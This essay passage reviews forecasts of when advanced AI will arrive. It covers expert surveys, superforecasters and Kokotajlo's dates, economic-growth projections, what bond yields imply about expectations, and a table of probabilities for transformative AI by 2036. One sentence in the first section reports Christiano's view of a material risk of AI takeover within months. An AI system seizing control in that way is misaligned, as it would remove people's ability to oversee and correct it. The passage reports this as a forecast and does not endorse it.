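Nearly every group now expects advanced AI sooner than it did. AI Impacts' 2022 survey of 738 researchers gave a median date of about 2059, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. The 2023 survey gave 2047, and the latest gives 2042. On Metaculus, the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 20%, where AGI counted as having arrived if the philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed that it existed. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel give roughly 40% by 2047, using a different test.

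Forecasters close to the subject have revised their forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace remote workers was once 2027, but he later moved it to a later date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives median dates for fully automated coding of 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for his colleague Eli Lifland. After METR's November report, the AI Futures Project moved its dates five months earlier. The Business Times reports that the project now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Christiano now sees a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months.

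In *AI #194*, Zvi thinks that people updated too much on the METR report, partly because they hadn't updated enough before it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, concludes that no group of forecasters is especially reliable. The groups also watch the same few measurements and read one another's work, so their agreement that AI is coming sooner is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

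The panel seems to have been too cautious about the near term. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than half a year.

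### Forecasts of growth itself

Few of these people forecast economic output. The best survey of economists is still the 2018 one that Davidson discusses, and its questions didn't mention AI. Predicting output from a forecast of when AI will be able to do most work also requires an estimate of how quickly companies will use it.

Alexander treats this delay as a separate question. AI could shorten it by doing the work that makes new technology hard to adopt, such as connecting a company's systems and training its staff. He considers regulation a very strong argument for a longer delay, and the main reason it might exceed three years.

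Cotra sees a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers, which she called 10,000 years of progress in 25 (Wiblin, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*). In Roodman's series, total output has risen 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE, and repeating that by 2050 would take growth of about 56% a year. Output per person has risen only 24-fold, and repeating that would take about 14% a year. If progress means higher living standards, her prediction could come true without growth passing the 30% a year threshold for explosive growth.

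AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than either figure. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Wiblin calculates that at this rate it would equal world output in early 2028. Like von Foerster's population curve, this calculation mainly shows that the trend has to break. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reaches $200 billion a year by December, as Wiblin expects, it will be less than 0.2% of world output.

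### What interest rates can reveal

Investors put money behind their expectations, so bond prices might reveal whether they expect an explosion. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should therefore raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a standard model,

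real interest rate = ρ + θ × *g* + *d*

where ρ measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *d* is the yearly chance of extinction, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. When the three economists wrote, American inflation-protected bonds lasting 30 years paid between 1% and 2%. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within that time.

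But the formula describes investors who are certain of what will happen. Suppose instead that they see a chance *p* of being dead, or so rich that the money hardly matters, when a bond pays out in *T* years. The bond is then worth 1 − *p* times its normal price, which raises its yearly return by −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*.

| Chance of explosion or extinction before the bond pays out | Extra yearly return, 10-year bond | Extra yearly return, 30-year bond |
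|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 76% | 14.3 points | 4.8 points |

These are close to the largest effects one could expect, because money paid soon after an explosion began would still have much of its value. Nobody knows the normal real rate to within a percentage point over 30 years, since government borrowing and ageing populations also move it. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider an explosion nearly certain, but weak evidence of whether investors give it a 10% chance or none.

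There are other reasons to doubt interest rates as a guide. Someone who expects extinction can profit from that belief only by borrowing and spending beforehand, and banks limit how much they lend. A worker who expects AI to take their job may save more, which pushes rates down. Most bond traders may also never have thought seriously about transformative AI.

Share prices are no clearer a guide to expected growth. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November 2026. The Business Times found this perverse, given the company's own warnings about AI, but also sensible, because investors profit if the fears are overblown and lose nothing extra by holding the shares if they aren't. Buyers only had to expect large profits, which Anthropic could earn even in an economy growing by 3% a year.

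### Is "more than 10% by 2036" too low?

Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 should have fallen through the passage of time alone. If the chance is 0.7% a year, as his estimate implies, only about 7% remains for the ten years from 2027. Davidson's central case, which uses only the number of years AI researchers have failed as evidence, drops from 4.2% for the original period to 2.6%. Anyone who still says 10% has therefore become more optimistic about the speed of AI.

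Recent forecasts put the chance higher. The figures in the second and third rows are based on a constant chance each year. The figure for Ord is interpolated between his one in five chance within five years and his median of 2038.

| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky, transformative AI (2021) | More than 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, AGI (2026) | About 16% |
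| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, impact at least as great as agriculture's (2026) | About 27% |
| Cotra, transformative AI (2022) | 35% |
| Ord, transformative AI (2026) | About 43% |
| Kokotajlo, AI that matches top experts (2026) | 76% |

All of these forecasts are compatible with a probability of "more than 10%", but 10% now looks too low as a best guess. The strongest support for a higher number comes from the superforecasters, who were chosen for predicting other things well and mostly don't work on AI. Their answers about agriculture-sized impact imply about 24% by 2036. Moving from 7% to 24% requires evidence that is about four times as likely to appear if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. AI's progress over five years, from writing paragraphs to writing most of a leading company's code, could reasonably be evidence that strong.

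The case for a probability above 50% is weaker, because it depends on feedback in AI research that METR has only begun to detect, and on AI becoming as good at running a laboratory or a business as it is at programming. An estimate of 20–35% would give weight to the capability evidence without assuming that either development will happen on schedule.

The next two years won't settle the matter unless something dramatic happens. Kokotajlo gives a 72% chance that transformative AI won't arrive before the current American presidential term ends in January 2029. If it doesn't, his 76% for 2036 should fall only to about 67%. Someone with the panel's view of AGI would have put the chance of no arrival by then at about 97%, so that outcome is only about 1.3 times as likely on the panel's view as on Kokotajlo's. Zvi nevertheless expects some people to call the early forecasts discredited if the world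 looks normal at the end of 2027.
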